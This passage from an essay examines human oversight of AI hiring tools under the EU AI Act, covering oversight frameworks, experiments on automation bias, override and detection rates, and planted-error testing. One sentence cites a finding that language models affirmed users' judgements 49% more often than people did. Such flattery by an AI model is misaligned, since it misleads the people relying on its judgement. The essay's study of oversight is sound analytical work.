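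Applied to AI oversight, Waldman's findings suggest that the parts of Article 14 most likely to be put into practice are those that engineers and lawyers can produce, such as a log, a button or a role description. Neither profession usually ensures that the recruiter has the time and confidence to disagree. The start-up's plan to address automation bias with a warning fits this prediction, although one company doesn't confirm it.

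Bamberger and Mulligan's hopeful case carries over less easily, because their officers had outside pressure they could take to the board. A regulator brought cases, advocates and journalists complained, and American state laws forced companies to tell people when their data had leaked. The compliance manager in the hiring project has less of this pressure. The Act doesn't require a company to appoint an oversight officer, and its duties for recruitment tools don't apply yet. A data leak also tends to come to light, while an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects can't know that a recruiter spent 12 seconds on the file.

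Regulators could provide some of the missing pressure to test human oversight. If they could ask any employer for the results of its latest planted-error test, the compliance manager would have a reason to run one and a figure to show the board when asking for another recruiter.

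## Does the oversight each profession builds work?

If recruiters catch only 15 of 50 planted errors, the employer knows that its oversight is weak but not why. The recruiters may have lacked the time to check the scores, the knowledge to recognise a faulty one, the power to change it or the motivation to do so. Each problem needs a different remedy, usually from a different profession.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

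Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what they see as the main purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. Their team includes psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter whose manager cancels every reversal doesn't have this power, even if the button works.
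- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour could meet the other three conditions and still make the outcome worse.

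On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Effective oversight combines that responsibility with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given use.

They find that Article 14 of the AI Act covers power and knowledge fairly well but has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They expect the Act's large fines to encourage compliance, but fines on a company may do little to motivate a recruiter at the end of a long shift. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses three markers to interpret "effective": the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. She also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer (Leiden University, 2026).

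The conditions help show where each profession's work on the hiring project stops. The matches in this table are inferences from what the professions typically produce.

| Profession | What it builds | Condition it mainly supports | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | A recruiter's formal right to reverse a rejection | Power, on paper | A manager who accepts reversals |
| Engineers | A confirmation step, reasons for each score, a log | Power in the software, and some knowledge | Knowledge of where the tool is confidently wrong |
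| Product teams | A screen that asks for the recruiter's view before showing the score | Knowledge and self-control | Enough time for each case |
| Risk officers | Limits on override rates, and tests with planted errors | None directly, but they can show that a condition is missing | The standing to get it fixed |

No profession is clearly responsible for the recruiter's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The employer's head of recruitment is in a similar position, because they are responsible for the review and presumably also have to fill jobs quickly.

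Recruiters who expect to answer for their decisions may pay more attention. But if they have to explain only their overrides, they may avoid overriding the tool instead.

### The oversight layer and the task layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines effectiveness by results: oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Two of its 20 authors also worked on the four conditions, so the similarities between the papers don't independently support either one.

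The framework separates a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. In its hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The task layer includes the tool, the radiologists who use it to reach a diagnosis and the hospital's clinical procedures. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance, along with their software, time and lines of communication.

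Oversight may need at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many cases and may redesign the tool or the workflow around it. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. In the hiring project, recruiters would handle real-time oversight, the engineer and the risk officer systemic oversight, and the lawyer or compliance manager compliance oversight.

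Recruiters, however, work in both the task layer, when they decide who gets an interview, and the oversight layer, when they look for faulty scores. The framework's examples also put radiologists in both layers. An employer that uses the framework should therefore write down which job a recruiter is doing at each step, since someone trying to clear a queue may not be looking for faults.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness:

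1. In a *handover*, a person takes over safely when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
2. In *error detection*, a person recognises inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
3. In *synergy*, a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

The paper includes a template for recording who oversees what, with examples from several fields. The examples show that people can fill in the template, but not that using it helps organisations prevent harm.

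### A warning to 477 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on oversight in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

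The researchers first asked 528 other people to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay from an investment made with borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

A group of 460 participants chose without AI. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

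The professionals were equally likely to follow the two AIs. Without AI they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, but with the generic AI it became a bias against women, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. Telling people about the tool's bias evidently didn't stop it from influencing them. That should worry any vendor who plans to counter automation bias with a warning, although a warning about a biased tool isn't quite the same as one about over-reliance.

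The professionals often departed from the AI's advice. When it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by following the advice. They didn't use this independent judgement to remove the discrimination.

In later interviews, 13 participants explained that they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also lacked feedback on how their decisions turned out and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about when it would be appropriate to disregard, override or reverse an output. An employer could give its written answer to the recruiters as well as to the auditor.

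EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from its experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient, and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't show that oversight can't work. In the framework's terms, the participants were in the task layer, because their job was to pick good applicants and nobody had assigned them to look for discrimination. The experiment also used adding up numbers as a stand-in for a job, which is a weak substitute for real work.

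### Reviewers who undid part of the bias

People accepted a larger share of AI advice in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online chose three of five candidates for interview. Each set of five included two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with CVs of similar quality, and a fifth candidate who was plainly unqualified. Participants completed four sets, the first without AI, and had four minutes for each. The analysis covers 1,526 sets.

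Because participants had to choose three candidates, a valid selection always contained a majority from one group. Without AI, they favoured white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that had no bias, a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, or a severe bias in which all recommended candidates came from one group.

With moderate bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. For high-status jobs, one version of the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and people did so 75% of the time. Only severe bias met some resistance:

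| Job and group favoured by the AI | AI favours white candidates | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status, white | 100% | 49% | 90% |
| High-status, non-white | 0% | 49% | 9% |
| Low-status, white | 100% | 41% | 85% |
| Low-status, non-white | 0% | 41% | 14% |

Human review did help here. Reviewers' choices were about 9 to 15 percentage points less extreme than the AI's, which undid between a fifth and a third of the distortion, measured against what people chose without AI. Reviewers still did much worse than people working without AI.

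In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, concluded that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Wilson also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, so such review is probably common.

The design helps explain why moderate bias got through. When two candidates are equally good, following the AI's advice doesn't produce a visibly bad choice. The bias appears only in the pattern across recommendations, and each participant saw just one set with moderate bias. Someone who compared 100 recommendations would easily notice a split of 74 to 26. An employer that relies on individual recruiters to catch discrimination may therefore be relying on the people least able to see it, and systemic oversight is better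 suited to the task.

One possible remedy was to have people take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing a candidate. This seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but it would be worth testing again before an employer pays for it, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis. They also had less than a minute for each CV, so the results may not apply to a recruiter who has ten minutes for each.

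Some studies have found more favourable results. Sterz and colleagues cite several in which operators caught an automated system's errors, including one on decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged scientific statements better after reading two AI systems' arguments for opposite sides. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI that is usually but not always right, finds that it is difficult to help such judges.

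Nearly all of this evidence comes from people doing artificial tasks for researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the whole field on similar grounds, saying that most work either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The experiments show which failures an employer should look for, but an employer can't learn its own recruiters' detection rate from them.

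### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A risk officer might use the override rate to monitor the control because it is easier to collect than a detection rate. But very different reviewers can have the same override rate.

Suppose recruiters review 1,500 results, of which 150 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 90 of the errors and wrongly changes 54 correct results, for a total of 144 changes, or 9.6% of the results. Another reviewer also changes 9.6% of the results, but at random, and so catches about 14 errors.

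| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct results changed | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9.6% | 90 | 54 | 114 |
| Random | 9.6% | about 14 | about 130 | about 265 |
| Perfect | 10% | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The careful reviewer reduces the number of wrong results from 150 to 114, while the random one increases it to about 265. Even a perfect reviewer's override rate is only slightly different from theirs. The override rate combines the tool's error rate (*e*), the share of errors the reviewer catches (*d*), and the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly changes (*f*).

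override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the careful reviewer, the rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.096. Many other combinations of values give the same rate, so nobody can infer the quality of the review from it. Approval rates for coding agents have the same weakness.

The value of a review also depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose the vendor improves the tool so that only 75 of the 1,500 results are wrong. The careful reviewer, whose abilities haven't changed, now catches 45 errors but wrongly changes 57 correct results. The override rate falls to 6.8%, and the review raises the number of wrong results from 75 to 87. If all errors matter equally, the employer would get better results without this reviewer. If wrongful rejections matter more than weak candidates reaching an interview, whether the review helps depends on which kind of mistake the reviewer makes.

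Planted errors measure *d* but not *f*. A recruiter who changed every result would catch all 50 planted errors and get a perfect score. To measure *f*, the employer also needs to mix cases that it knows the tool got right into the same queue and count how often recruiters wrongly change them. Reviewing 50 such cases at 12 minutes each would take another ten hours.

### The price of a convincing test

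A regulator checking compliance has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Checklists can miss failures, as the first section explained, and Langer and colleagues add that a checklist could grow indefinitely. For example, the item "the overseer has had adequate training" can lead to others on the overseer's skills, the course content and the maximum length of a shift.

An experiment can show whether reviewers catch errors, but it can take up much of their time. Suppose the employer wants to know whether a new screen raises the detection rate from 60% to 70%. It would need roughly 350 planted errors for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. At ten minutes each, the 700 reviews would take about 117 hours, nearly a third of the recruiters' month. Reviewing the correct cases that have to be mixed in with the errors would take more time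 still.

Other kinds of work need their own tests. Someone supervising an automated vehicle has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter or a credit officer may need training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues add that it often takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion, such as which explanations help reviewers, and that standards may have to draw on analyses that combine those studies.

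Some requirements don't have a right answer to test against. An experimenter can plant an arithmetic error and see whether a reviewer catches it, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A reviewer who passes under one definition may fail under another.

Langer and colleagues would add an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, so it might be better to consider the stakes as well when deciding whether to run an experiment. For the recruitment tool, a file with every training certificate would seem to leave little doubt, and only an experiment with planted errors would show that recruiters catch 15 out of 50.

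### Proof beforehand or distrust afterwards

Perhaps a company shouldn't be allowed to rely on reviewers until it has evidence that their oversight works. Green (2021) argues for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on 41 policies from around the world. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that the research mostly shows they can't. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame a front-line worker for failing to step in when something goes wrong.

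Green proposes a review by institutions in two stages:

1. A public agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works.
2. The public must be able to review this justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it gains approval.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. For the recruitment tool, the employer would have to run the planted-error test before signing the contract, while it could still decide not to buy. But the proposal is about governments, and a private employer has no electorate to ask. It might instead show the results to the workers' representatives, whom the AI Act only requires it to inform.

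The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also discriminated when they worked without AI. An employer that rejects an AI tool because reviewers can't oversee it well enough should check that its recruiters make fairer decisions without it.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that the solution lies in institutions, but focuses on how to organise oversight when overseers are fallible. Laux draws on the idea in democratic theory that citizens can trust a government partly because its institutions are built on distrust of the people in office. In the same way, an organisation should assume that its overseers will sometimes fail and arrange their work accordingly.

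Overseers can fail because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives. Laux also separates first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. This gives four problems, illustrated here with the hiring project:

| | Lack of competence | Wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree | A recruiter can't recognise a faulty score | A recruiter gets a bonus for clearing the queue |
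| Second-degree | An auditor can't interpret the log | An auditor reports to the manager who bought the tool |

Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. They are meant mainly for public bodies but can be relevant to companies. In the hiring project, recruiters might have to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the tool, and might lose their reviewing role unless they pass a new test every six months. Two people might decide difficult cases together, and neither could change the rejection threshold. Rejected applicants could challenge the result, and the employer could publish its detection rates.

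More checks don't necessarily catch more errors. If two recruiters each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because the chance that both miss an error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If both look at the same misleading score first and miss the same errors, they still catch only 60%, with twice the work. The employer would have to test the two recruiters together to learn how many errors they catch.

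The two proposals complement each other. Green's requirement could stop an employer from adopting a tool that nobody can oversee, which distrust of individual reviewers wouldn't do. Evidence gathered before the purchase goes out of date when the vendor updates the tool or experienced recruiters leave, and Laux's periodic mandates would then force somebody to test again.

### The people around the loop

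The four conditions and Article 14 both focus on a person and a system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. In this view, recruiters develop expertise through dealings with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and can't simply apply it anywhere.

Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by asking one another. Banks expects AI to make them do this less, because precise scores and fluent answers seem certain. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. A recruiter who gets used to AI agreeing may become less willing to hear a colleague disagree.

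The second relationship is between users and developers. Most overseers did not help design the system they oversee, and the hypothetical recruiters received a finished tool from a vendor. Banks argues that professionals can help choose and correct data, monitor models and explain what their work requires. Banks also argues that developers need to study workplaces as well as consult individual experts. The third relationship is with the people affected. A rejected applicant may know at once that the tool misread a qualification, while the recruiter has no reason to suspect it.

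In the essay, Banks argues from existing research and doesn't test whether closer relationships lead to fewer errors. An employer could test part of the argument by letting recruiters in one group discuss doubtful cases while those in another work alone, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

Comparing notes should help reviewers catch some errors they would miss alone. Suppose five recruiters split the month's 4,000 provisional rejections, which include 40 career changers whom the tool scored wrongly. Each recruiter sees about eight of them among 800 files, few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. If the recruiters compare notes, they have 40 similar cases and a good reason to suspect the tool. They can correct those 40 results themselves, but the tool will make the same mistake next month unless someone at the vendor acts on what they found.
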